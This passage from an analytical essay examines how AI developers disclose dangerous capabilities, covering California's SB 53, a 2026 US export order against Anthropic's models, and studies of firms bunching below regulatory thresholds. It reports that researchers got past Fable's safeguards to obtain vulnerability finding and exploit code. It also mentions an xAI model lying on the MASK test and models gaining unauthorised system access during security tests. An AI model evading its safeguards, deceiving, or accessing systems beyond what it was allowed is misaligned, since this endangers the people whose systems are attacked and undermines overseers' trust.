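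SaferAI found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. Many promised to develop safeguards later instead of specifying them. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words like "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. SaferAI concluded that outsiders often can't tell whether a company has kept its commitments, and noted that it remains unclear what counts as a violation of SB 53.

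The low scores don't show that companies were avoiding liability. Companies began publishing such frameworks in 2023, about two years before SB 53 became law, and a developer may write vaguely because it doesn't yet know which safeguards will work. The study also measured what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. But technical uncertainty can't explain all of the vagueness, because a framework that combined the best practice of any company on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median.

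Anthropic's conduct is better evidence of a response to the law. Gallagher reports that shortly before SB 53 took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it and left its more detailed safety policy voluntary. She says the framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. If so, Anthropic could concede that a model had crossed a threshold in its detailed policy without creating much of a legal duty under the framework. Gallagher thinks an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had complied, because the framework is so easy to satisfy.

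A precise promise had already caused trouble for xAI. In August 2025 it published a framework that barred it from releasing a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9 per cent of the time, and argued that the limit didn't apply to coding models. SB 53 was not yet in force, but a company that made the same mistake now could face a penalty as well as criticism, so its lawyers would have good reason to remove the numerical limit from its framework.

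SB 53's lack of detailed rules may be a strength. Gallagher cites Dean Ball's argument that the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. A company may also make more ambitious promises in a voluntary policy if failing to keep one isn't illegal. But the state then can't directly enforce the promises that are most useful to the public.

New York's requirement for detail may make frameworks with little detail harder to defend from January, depending on how the state's new office interprets it. California's law bans misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear, so it also covers some promises made outside the framework it requires. If a company told the public that it was following its voluntary policy while ignoring it, the Attorney General might have a case, but would have to show that the statement was unreasonable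 or made in bad faith.

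## What a concession tells governments, customers and investors

A developer that makes a concession tells people that its model is both dangerous and powerful. It can't easily say one without the other, because a model that can break into well-defended software can probably do a lot of ordinary work too. The developer loses money when people respond to the danger, for example by restricting or avoiding the model, but it can make money when they respond to the power by buying the model or investing in the company.

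A concession suggests that a model is powerful and dangerous, and governments may react badly to either. Officials who aren't worried about accidents may still want to keep a powerful model away from foreign armies. The main evidence for the claim that admitting danger invites intervention is from June 2026, when the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models for eighteen days.

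### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. It had told the government about the plan several times and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

On Thursday night, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws for them and written code showing how to exploit one. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

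On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull Fable. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without describing the threat. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

The letter barred Anthropic from giving either model to any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company announced that it was shutting off both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its other models stayed on sale.

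The Commerce Department had never used export controls against an AI model until it told Anthropic that the company now needed a licence to export the two models. This kind of notice takes effect immediately and requires no public consultation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in a few countries, such as Russia and China, but applied to foreigners from every country. The essay also questions whether answering a foreigner's prompt counts as an export, since the user never receives the model's weights or code. The company Legion Legaltech sued the government over the order on 23 June.

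The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations on 26 June. Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique but produced more false positives. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

In return, Anthropic agreed to work on protocols for its current and future models and to report malicious activity, according to a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick seen by the Reuters journalists Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic also offered the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, staff to help test them, and a significant amount of computing.

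In the earlier invented example, a developer lost $200 million for each month it held back a new model. At that rate, eighteen days would cost $120 million, not counting losses from customers who left because they no longer trusted the supply.

### What weaker models could do

Anthropic tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report. Three less capable ones (its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7) could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, at least eight including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration of how to exploit one of the flaws. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed nothing that only Mythos could do.

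The company had an obvious interest in that result, but several outsiders agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had seen the report, thought the researchers had only asked what ordinary defenders would ask. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the ability a normal feature of any model built to write secure code. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, quotes one of them, Chris Wysopal of the security company Veracode, who said the normal response to a jailbreak is to tell the developer and let it fix the problem.

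David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, gave a very different account. He said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026).

Anthropic's tests are better evidence about this particular jailbreak than about whether the safeguards have larger gaps. Fable's safeguards were the only barrier between the public and a model that Anthropic itself described as better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws, so an official who learned of a small gap in them could reasonably fear a larger one. However, researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre later examined both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

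### Whether admitting danger drew the order

Anthropic announced in April that models of this class were dangerous, and the government then stopped it from selling one. OpenAI kept selling GPT-5.5, which could find the same flaws. Anthropic may have suffered for its candour, but the difference in treatment does not prove it.

Some evidence suggests that a developer's concession can influence government policy. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. Much of what the public knew about that bar came from Anthropic's announcement. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* also traces the President's June executive order to that announcement.

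But earlier concessions had not led to an export ban. Anthropic and OpenAI both conceded biology thresholds in 2025, and OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. None of those models was banned from export, which suggests that conceding a threshold is not enough to bring a ban. In April, Anthropic had gone further by claiming that its model was far ahead of everything else in hacking.

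Anthropic had been working with national security agencies for weeks, and the government had helped test Fable's safeguards, so officials could have learned how capable the model was even if Anthropic had told the public nothing. The government may therefore have reacted to the model's ability rather than to what Anthropic said about it.

Another possible explanation for the June order is the administration's feud with Anthropic. The company had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled it a "supply-chain risk". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the order as proof that the Pentagon was right to drop the company. *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, from the AI newsletter Transformer, found it hard to tell whether the government was acting on safety concerns or trying to crush a company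 it disliked. Even the Center for American Progress, a harsh critic of the administration, grants that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

Anthropic's behaviour that Friday may have mattered too. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" and said the order would never have happened if the company had paused access or moved to fix the problem. Anthropic replied that it had seen only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Who refused what is still disputed, but a refusal would explain why the government issued such a sweeping order.

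Amazon's motives are also unclear. It had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic but also sells rival models. An analyst quoted by Roytburg thought Amazon would often see Anthropic as the enemy. That might explain why Amazon called the White House, but not why the White House agreed with Amazon.

### GPT-5.6

OpenAI's next release is close to a test of these explanations. The company had no feud with the Pentagon like Anthropic's, and it had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month. If the administration had only been punishing Anthropic, OpenAI should have been able to launch as it liked.

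On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that there were around 20 partners and that the government had to approve each one, which OpenAI had not expected. OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government which partners were taking part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news", and the company wrote that such a process should not become the long-term default.

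The wider release followed thirteen days later, on 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described the decision as the administration lifting its restrictions. A White House official objected that no permission was "required or granted" and that companies alone decided when to release their models.

The government's request to OpenAI partly answers whether it was singling Anthropic out, though the technology writer Lee (2026) treats it as the answer in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*. The government was willing to restrict a powerful model from a company it got on with, so the model's capability mattered. But OpenAI received a request before launch, while Anthropic received an order three days after launch. OpenAI's cooperation could explain the difference, and so could Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon.

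The two cases suggest that Anthropic's rivals escaped scrutiny only until they had a comparable model. Anthropic's warning probably brought that scrutiny sooner, and made Mythos the standard for judging later models. It is much harder to show that silence would have prevented the intervention, because there is no known case of an equally capable model whose developer denied that it was dangerous.

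The government's role has since become more permanent, but no more public. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress argued in August that the government's steps together amounted to a licensing system, though no single step had created one. He saw the export order as an implicit threat to any company that declined to join the "voluntary" framework. A person quoted by Axios in June had expected the same effect: "Companies will not screw with the White House." When Conner wrote *The Many Open Questions* for Lawfare in October, outsiders still didn't know who had access to the framework or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

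A system like this could make conceding a threshold less damaging to a developer than it was in June. If the government tests every leading model itself, it learns little from the developer's own finding, so a developer gains less by denying the danger. That holds only if officials apply the same standard to every company, and outsiders cannot check this while the framework is secret.

### What customers heard

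The public may not notice the difference between a precaution and a firm finding. OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent High in biology only as a precaution, but in July 2025 Fortune ran Nolan's article under a headline about OpenAI warning that the agent "has the ability to aid dangerous bioweapon development". Nolan explained further down that the rating was a precaution. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) is also firmer in its title than in its first sentence, which says only that the model "might" raise the risk.

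The journalists weren't wholly to blame. Boaz Barak of OpenAI had posted that the biological risk was "very real" and that releasing the model without thorough safeguards would have been deeply irresponsible. He had also written that nobody could be sure the model would enable a novice, but that caveat was harder to put in a headline. A developer that chooses precautionary activation because it sounds milder may therefore gain little from the wording.

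In June 2026, the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised business customers to find every internal tool that might call on the suspended models, including tools that automatically switch to the newest version. Before moving to another model, a company might also have to check its promises to its own customers and its rules on handling data. Customers that have been through this may prefer a slightly weaker model that nobody can switch off.

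The day after the order, a Chinese competitor, Z.ai, released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 and promoted it as free of borders. A Japanese competitor, Sakana, advertised its own model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Lawfare treats these announcements as deliberate responses to the ban. Z.ai must have started building its model before the order, but it could still choose what to emphasise at the release.

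There is some evidence that customers also responded to the power of Anthropic's models. Ramp, which helps businesses manage their spending, tracks how many of its customers pay for each developer's products. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reports that Anthropic's share reached 34.4 per cent in April, the month it announced Mythos Preview, while OpenAI's fell to 32.3 per cent, putting Anthropic ahead for the first time.

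Anthropic was gaining on OpenAI before the announcement, so the announcement can't explain all of its growth. OpenAI's lead had already shrunk from 11 percentage points in February to 4.6 in March, and on 11 April Ramp (2026) predicted that Anthropic would overtake it within two months. Anthropic sold Mythos Preview only to selected partners, so nearly all of these businesses were buying other Claude models. The announcement may still have improved the company's reputation.

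Ramp had also seen adoption of Anthropic's products speed up after the Pentagon called the company a security risk. Customers either ignored the official warning or counted it in Anthropic's favor.

Anthropic kept growing after the June ban, though the ban may have slowed it. Ramp Economics Lab's *Cracks in the AI thesis* reports that 43.5 per cent of businesses were paying the company by July, up 1.1 points in a month. The average gain in the two previous months was about 4 points, assuming Ramp's method stayed the same. The article also reports that fewer businesses than expected had taken up Fable. The ban is only one possible reason, since cheaper open models were gaining ground and Anthropic admitted that its 30-day data-retention rule "carries real costs" with customers.

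### What investors heard

Anthropic was still a private company in April and June and had no public share price, so the available evidence of how investors reacted to the Mythos announcement and the ban is indirect.

When the ban came, Anthropic had already filed confidentially to go public, at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. Roytburg wrote that investors now had to consider whether that valuation reflected the risk of a government willing to switch off the company's main product overnight. The forecasting company FutureSearch lowered its estimate of the chance that Anthropic would go public by 21 May 2027 from about 88 to about 78 per cent. It expected the delay to come mainly from regulators reviewing extra disclosures, and less from weaker demand for the shares.

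In September, bankers were discussing a valuation of up to $2 trillion for Anthropic. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, 45 per cent more than in the second quarter. Mowshowitz considered that disappointing by Anthropic's standards and named the data-retention rule as one of several causes. Investors seem to have treated the ban as a problem that a company growing very fast could survive, though nobody can tell how high the valuation would have been without it.

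Anthropic published its prospectus, the document that informs potential shareholders about a company, on 26 October. Its risk factors fill over 90 pages and run to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Length alone is poor evidence of danger, because many of those pages concern ordinary matters such as computing contracts, and the quantum computing company Quantinuum used 50,400 words for its own risk factors.

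Anthropic's S-1 includes some unusual risk factors. The company warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its models' abilities might advance faster than its safety measures. It also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic doubted whether the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophic accident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

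Anthropic told investors in its IPO filing that its public positions on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". As Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, the company mentioned investigations, worse treatment in government contracts and in visa decisions for its staff, and the possible return of export controls. It thought it might face enforcement that similar rivals would not, but it expected to continue its political advocacy.

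In this passage, a developer formally states that candour about safety can be expensive. But shareholders can sue a company that leaves out an important risk, so its lawyers have reason to include anything that might go wrong. The passage shows that Anthropic considered such treatment possible, not that it had measured how likely it was. It also covers the company's views and advocacy in general, and conceding a threshold is only one part of those.

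Mills called Anthropic's prospectus unusually candid, but Mowshowitz thought the company had played down the danger "quite a lot", mentioning existential risk only briefly and trying to sound like a normal business. They were using different standards, since Anthropic's warnings are extreme for a prospectus but mild compared with what its own people say. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment research, had written in September that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within the decade above 10 per cent, and that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

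### Warnings as marketing

After the Mythos announcement, Altman compared Anthropic to someone who builds a bomb and then offers to sell shelters for $100 million, but only to customers they choose. He granted that some of the safety concerns were real, but thought fear was probably the most effective way to justify keeping AI in the hands of a few people who consider themselves trustworthy (Neowin, *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*).

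The charge doesn't require anyone at Anthropic to be lying, because a company can benefit from a warning it sincerely believes. The warning advertises the model's power. Limiting access makes the model seem more desirable and leaves few buyers able to test the claim. The company also gains influence over any rules that follow. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) adds that talk of catastrophe had unusually few drawbacks for Anthropic, and had helped it recruit and stand out from other laboratories.

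Altman's record weakens his position as a critic, though not the argument. He wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and in 2023 he signed a public statement about the risk of extinction from AI, as Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* reports. He also runs Anthropic's main competitor.

The best reply to the charge that Anthropic's warning was advertising is that the company also did things an advertiser would avoid. It kept Mythos Preview off the general market, subsidised its Glasswing partners, and later sold Fable with safeguards that annoyed many customers. A company that exaggerates a product's power doesn't usually give it to 50 expert organisations, but Anthropic's partners could check its claims about the model, and they used it to find thousands of serious flaws.

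A simple test helps to separate the two readings: a warning that costs the speaker something is more credible than a free one. The cost has to be large enough, however. Let b be what a developer gains when people believe that its model is powerful, and c what it expects the warning to cost. A developer with an ordinary model will exaggerate the danger if b is greater than c. A developer with a truly dangerous model also gains h from alerting defenders, as in Ding's model. Only the developer with the dangerous model will warn when

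b < c < b + h

Suppose that b is $100 million and h is $150 million:

| Expected cost of warning | Developer with an ordinary model | Developer with a dangerous model | What a warning reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Warns | Warns | Nothing |
| $50 million | Warns | Warns | Nothing |
| $120 million | Stays silent | Warns | The model is dangerous |
| $300 million | Stays silent | Stays silent | Nobody warns |

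Signing a statement about extinction is weak evidence because it costs a company almost nothing. Conceding a threshold is stronger evidence when the developer's framework then requires expensive safeguards. Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos Preview falls in between. The company gave up about two months of sales, but it was short of computing capacity and may not have been able to serve the whole market anyway.

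The June suspension isn't evidence that the April warning was sincere. A loss can show that a developer means what it says only if the developer expected that loss when it spoke, and Anthropic evidently didn't expect to lose Fable three days after launch. By contrast, when OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra had reached its Critical level in cybersecurity, it knew that the government had withdrawn another company's model and limited the release of one of OpenAI's. That makes the announcement harder to dismiss as advertising. But a developer with a similar finding and less confidence in its relations with Washington now has more reason not to disclose it.

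## How firms in other industries stay just below thresholds

AI developers have reasons to play down a dangerous ability and reasons to advertise it, and there are so few advanced models that it is hard to tell which reasons prevail. Economists have many more cases in other industries, where thousands of firms face costs that jump once a firm reaches a certain size. If firms shrink to avoid the jump, or merely report a smaller size, unusually many will appear just below the threshold, a pattern economists call "bunching".

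### How economists detect bunching

A researcher sorts firms by size and counts how many fall into each narrow band. The next step is to estimate how many firms each band would contain if the threshold didn't exist, usually by fitting a smooth curve to the bands well away from it. The researcher then compares the two sets of numbers near the threshold. In this invented example, a rule applies to firms with 50 or more employees:

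| Employees | Firms expected | Firms found | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35–39 | 120 | 121 | +1 |
| 40–44 | 110 | 109 | −1 |
| 45–49 | 100 | 170 | +70 |
| 50–54 | 90 | 35 | −55 |
| 55–59 | 82 | 67 | −15 |
| 60–64 | 75 | 75 | 0 |

The band just below the threshold should contain 100 firms but contains 170. The two bands above it together have 70 fewer firms than expected, which suggests that the extra firms came from there. Chance is a poor explanation for an excess of 70, because a count that averages 100 typically varies by only about 10 (the square root of 100).

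The gap just above the threshold is a sign of a notch, because few firms stay where shrinking slightly would save them the whole jump in cost. At a kink, firms still cluster at the threshold but leave no gap above it.

The width of the gap shows roughly how much profit firms will give up to avoid the rule. Suppose that crossing the threshold costs €40,000 a year and that each extra employee adds €4,000 to profit. A firm that would otherwise have 55 employees loses €24,000 by stopping at 49 but saves €40,000, so it stops. A firm that would otherwise have 65 would lose €64,000 by stopping, so it grows and pays the €40,000. The loss and the saving are equal for a firm that would otherwise have 59, so the gap should end there.

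The method assumes that the curve would be smooth without the rule, and that the rule does not affect firms far from the threshold. Researchers check the first assumption by looking for clusters of firms in years before the rule existed, or at round numbers where no rule applies. They also need data on many firms. Kleven links the recent surge in such studies to the increased availability of administrative records, such as tax returns.

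### French firms with 49 employees

When French firms reach 50 employees, they take on duties such as sharing profits with their staff and setting up a works council, an elected body that represents employees and has its own budget. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) used tax records for all French firms from 1995 to 2007, concentrating on about 200,000 manufacturers. It found unusually many firms with 49 employees, a sharp drop at 50, and a shortfall that ended at about 59.

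They concluded that firms were staying small to avoid the duties, which they estimated to be equivalent to a 2.3 per cent tax on labour. They put the total loss at 3.4 per cent of France's GDP, partly because wages could not fall far enough to absorb the cost and unemployment rose instead. Their conclusion that firms were staying small assumes that firms declared their true number of employees.

In *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (2022), Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu compared two records of the same firms. Employers report a headcount on their tax returns and face no real penalty for getting it wrong, but their social security filings must list every employee, with dates and hours, and they can face heavy fines for omissions. When the researchers recalculated each firm's headcount from the social security records, using the tax return's definition,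 the cluster of firms at 49 employees disappeared.

Many firms had more employees than they declared. Economists distinguish a real response, in which a firm stays small, from a reporting response, in which it only appears small. *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022), a short version of the research, gives the best evidence that the misreporting was deliberate. About 50 per cent of firms slightly below the threshold declared too few employees, compared with about 70 per cent of firms that actually had 50. Only 10 to 20 per cent of firms of any size declared the right number, so there was plenty of carelessness too, but carelessness wouldn't suddenly increase at the size where a low number becomes useful. Firms with 50 employees were especially likely to leave out one person, firms with 51 to leave out two, and so on, so that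 each declared 49.

A false headcount helps a firm because other people rely on it. The legal headcount is complicated and employers don't publish it, so a trade union looking for firms that should have a works council can usually see only the declared number. Askenazy and colleagues found that when a firm's declared size passed 49, the chance that it had a works council the next year rose from about 25 to 60 per cent. They found no similar effect when the firm's actual size passed 49.

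Garicano and colleagues had also tried payroll data. They found a smaller drop at 50 and similar costs, but warned that the official full-time count left out almost a quarter of jobs. Askenazy and colleagues put those short and low-paid jobs back into the count and still found no crowd below 50, so their explanation of the crowd seems more convincing. It may also explain why Garicano and colleagues found that firms just below the threshold were unusually productive. They thought good firms were holding back their growth, but a firm that employs 55 people and declares 49 would also look unusually productive.

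### Banks that stay small

A bank has less room to misreport its size, because supervisors examine its accounts. Since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, American banks with more than $10 billion in assets have faced an additional regulator, a cap on debit-card fees and, at first, yearly tests of how they would cope with a crisis. Liberty Street Economics' *Fear of $10 Billion* (2016), a post by two employees of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, counts the banks with between $9 billion and $11 billion in assets in each quarter. The share of these observations below $10 billion rose from 48 per cent in roughly the five years before the Act to 77 per cent in the five years after it.

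According to the post, before the Act about 15 per cent of banks just under $10 billion crossed that threshold and stayed above it for the next four quarters. Afterwards, only about 7 per cent did. Some of the banks that stayed below may have been waiting for a merger large enough to make crossing worthwhile, in which case they were only postponing the cost.

An earlier threshold had a similar effect. *Strategically Staying Small* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) reports that banks bunched below $250 million in assets between 1996 and 2004, when larger banks faced heavier requirements under a law on lending to local communities. It reports no bunching there between 1986 and 1993, before the requirements changed.

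*Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2022) estimates the cost of the Dodd-Frank rules from the size of the crowds of banks just below the thresholds. The rules that began at $10 billion in assets were equivalent to a tax of 0.41 per cent on a bank's profits, and further rules at $50 billion added 0.11 per cent. A bank with $50 billion in assets would therefore pay about $4.2 million a year, enough to employ 52 compliance officers. The crowds shrank after Congress relaxed the rules in 2018, as one would expect if the rules had caused them.

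Banks usually estimated a much larger cost, and Alvero and colleagues suspect that the banks inflated their estimates to win lighter regulation. Companies' complaints about a rule are therefore a poor measure of what it costs them. But even a cost of half a per cent of profits can change what companies do.

### Mergers priced to avoid review

In the United States, companies must notify the competition authorities before a merger above a certain size. This threshold usually rises each year. Kepler, Naiker and Stewart (2023), in *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, found about 40 per cent more mergers than expected just below the threshold.

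*Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, a 2021 post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, covers American deals from 2001 to 2019. The cluster of deals just below the notification threshold moved with the threshold each year. There was no cluster just below the following year's threshold, which did not yet apply, or among hotel and property deals, which are exempt from notification whatever their size. It is hard to think of anything other than the notification rule that would produce this pattern.

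Buyers and sellers have some freedom in deciding what a deal is worth. They may agree on an earnout, a later payment that depends on how well the business does, and someone has to estimate its value in advance. A buyer can also offer a lower price and make up for it in other ways, such as by keeping the seller's chief executive in a job or asking for less compensation if the business turns out to have hidden problems. The deals just below the threshold were more likely to have terms like these. The number of deals below the threshold doesn't show how many really had a lower price and how many only had a lower reported value because of a low earnout estimate.

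After such mergers in retailing, prices rose for products that the buyer and its rivals both sold, compared with other products, so some customers appear to have paid more as a result. This case is closer to AI than the French one because a company avoided scrutiny and people outside it bore part of the harm.

Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, studied what happened when the United States abruptly raised its merger notification threshold. Among newly exempt mergers, investigations fell to almost zero and mergers between competitors rose sharply. Nearly all of the increase came from firms responding to the weaker scrutiny. AI developers can also raise their own capability thresholds, as Anthropic did when it dropped the lower of its two thresholds for AI research. Wollmann's result suggests watching what developers do with all models between an old threshold and a new one, not only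 those just below the new one.

### A threshold with little bunching

Public companies in the United States face stricter disclosure rules when their public float, the market value of the shares that outsiders hold, reaches $75 million. After accounting scandals at several large companies, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required an outside auditor to check a company's internal financial controls, but regulators applied that requirement only to companies at or above $75 million. Business groups often complained about the cost.

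Dharmapala (2023), in *Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach*, collected the figures that companies reported from 1993 to 2015. He sorted them into bands $1 million wide and fitted a curve to the bands between $50 million and $150 million, leaving out those from $66 million to $83 million, where companies might be reacting to the rule. He found no excess of companies just below the threshold before 2003. From 2003 to 2015, there were 151 more observations between $66 million and $75 million than the 1,121 he expected, an excess of about 13 per cent. Nearly all of that excess came before 2010.

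Dharmapala thinks his results cast doubt on claims that the rule was a heavy burden, but he points out that companies would also fail to bunch if reducing their public float were very expensive. A company in that position would stay above the threshold and pay the costs of being there, even if they were high.

Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2021), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, reached a less reassuring conclusion from similar data. They found significant bunching at $75 million and at two other thresholds, and estimated that disclosure and governance rules together cost the median public company 4.1 per cent of its market value. Columbia Business School gives 4.3 per cent for a later version of the study. To estimate the cost from the bunching, the researchers had to assume how much companies lose by replacing shares with debt, which they considered the main way to reduce the float. Modest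 bunching can therefore imply a large cost if companies find it hard to reduce their float. They also estimated that the total cost rose in the first years after the Act and then declined, which fits the disappearance of the bunching Dharmapala found.

Companies measure part of their float themselves. The share price is public, but each company decides which large shareholders count as insiders, whose shares are excluded from the float. Dharmapala describes a 2016 study by Gao of 716 companies, which compared the float each reported with a benchmark calculated from financial and ownership data. Companies that could expect higher costs from the auditing rule counted more shares as belonging to insiders. An earlier study by Gao and two colleagues found changes beyond how companies counted insiders' shares. Companies staying under the threshold invested less, paid out more to shareholders, and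 released more bad news in the quarter that determined their float.

In some countries, firms show even less sign of bunching below thresholds where their costs jump. Garicano and colleagues cite studies of employment rules in Italy, Portugal, Sri Lanka and India that found slower growth just below the thresholds but little effect on the distribution of firm sizes. They suggest that uneven enforcement, several overlapping rules or poor data may explain this.

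### What carries over to AI

A developer's finding about a model is like the headcount on a French tax return. The company produces it and is worse off if it is too high, and other people often have nothing better to rely on. The French firms understated their headcount on tax returns, which nobody checked, but not in payroll records, where errors brought fines. If developers respond the same way, their findings will be most biased where outsiders cannot repeat the tests.

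A French employer with 52 staff knows that a reported headcount of 49 is false, whereas a developer whose model passes some tests and fails others may not know whether it has crossed the threshold. The French data is therefore better evidence that companies misreport when it is safe to do so than that honest testers drift towards a convenient belief. Valuing earnouts and classifying shareholders are closer parallels, because a company can defend more than one answer. Studies of these cases show that companies used their discretion to reach convenient answers, but can't show whether the people involved believed what they wrote.

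A leading AI developer also gets far more scrutiny than a French firm with 49 employees. Journalists, rivals and independent testers examine its models, and it may be liable under California law for misleading statements. Both should make plain misreporting less common, but they do less to stop a developer from choosing the more favorable of two defensible readings of the same evidence.

Firms stopped bunching just below $75 million after 2009, which suggests that any tendency for AI developers to find their models below a threshold could also be temporary. The tendency should fade at each threshold once developers have built the safeguards that threshold requires.

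Dharmapala notes that companies may crowd just above the threshold instead of below it if strict disclosure rules make them more credible to investors. A developer that benefits from a reputation for powerful models and responsible conduct might likewise prefer to concede a little early. More verdicts of "cannot rule out" than expected, and fewer of "near", would be evidence for the charge that warnings are a form of marketing, although real caution would produce the same pattern.

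A firm can stay at 49 employees for years. Garicano and colleagues found that 12 per cent of firms with exactly 49 employees kept that number for two years running, compared with 4 per cent of firms with 47. Developers can't hold a leading model's abilities just under a threshold for long, because customers expect each model to be better than the last. They are more likely to postpone a concession, as the banks waiting for a merger did. A developer that conceded one model later than it should have might gain several months without the extra safeguards, but this would not create a lasting cluster of models just below the threshold.

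A real response would also be much more welcome in AI than it was in France. When a French firm turns away work to remain at 49 employees, the economy loses something and nobody gains much, whereas a developer that removes dangerous biology from a model's training to keep it below a capability threshold makes the public safer. Liberty Street Economics makes a similar point about banks, noting that a rule that discourages growth may be useful because very large banks can endanger the whole financial system. Having many models just below a capability threshold would be good if they really were less dangerous, but bad if developers had only described them that way.

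### Why counting AI findings would prove little

There would be too few AI developers' verdicts to use the bunching method, which would check whether too many of them fall just below a threshold. Ewens and colleagues had a few thousand listed companies and still described their sample as relatively small and noisy. In the New York Fed's 2016 post, only a handful of banks were near the $50 billion and $250 billion thresholds, too few to show whether banks were avoiding them. Alvero and colleagues later found bunching at $50 billion, so the lack of evidence in 2016 did not mean that banks were indifferent.

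A rough calculation shows how many cases a test needs. If a researcher expects n cases just below the threshold, chance typically moves the count by √n. A common rule is to take an excess seriously when it is at least twice that. With an excess of e, as a share of the expected number, the condition is

e × n ≥ 2√n, or n ≥ 4 / e²

| Size of the excess | Expected cases needed |
|---|---|
| 70%, as in the invented example | about 8 |
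| 40%, as for mergers | 25 |
| 13%, as for the $75 million line | about 220 |

These are minimum figures, because with only that many cases a researcher would miss a real effect of that size about half the time. The formula also assumes the expected number is known exactly.

Suppose that nine developers each release three important models a year and judge each one in three areas of danger, producing 81 findings. If one in ten is close to a threshold, a researcher has about eight useful cases a year, barely enough to detect even the largest effect in the table. The cases also aren't independent, because the same team may judge the same model in several areas, and one change of policy can affect all of a developer's verdicts. In an even smaller sample, where a researcher expected four findings of "near", chance alone would produce seven or more about 11 per cent of the time.

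More years of data would help less for AI than they did for banks. Researchers need to know how many models would be near a threshold if developers had no stake in the answer, and that number changes as models improve. Economists could look at banks before Dodd-Frank or companies before Sarbanes-Oxley, but AI has almost no useful earlier period, because developers began publishing capability thresholds in 2023, when their models had not yet come close to most of them.

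Capability thresholds are also written in words rather than numbers. A bank with $9.9 billion in assets is $100 million below the $10 billion threshold, but nobody can say how far a model is below "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice. Two developers may both call a model "near" the threshold and mean quite different things. Without a common scale, a researcher can't group models by their distance from the threshold or fit a curve to their distribution.

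### Training runs near the computing thresholds

The computing thresholds in AI laws are set on a numerical scale, so they suit the bunching method better. The EU presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, and the California and New York laws start at 10²⁶. If developers were avoiding the duties these laws impose, we would expect training runs to cluster just below each threshold and be scarce just above it.

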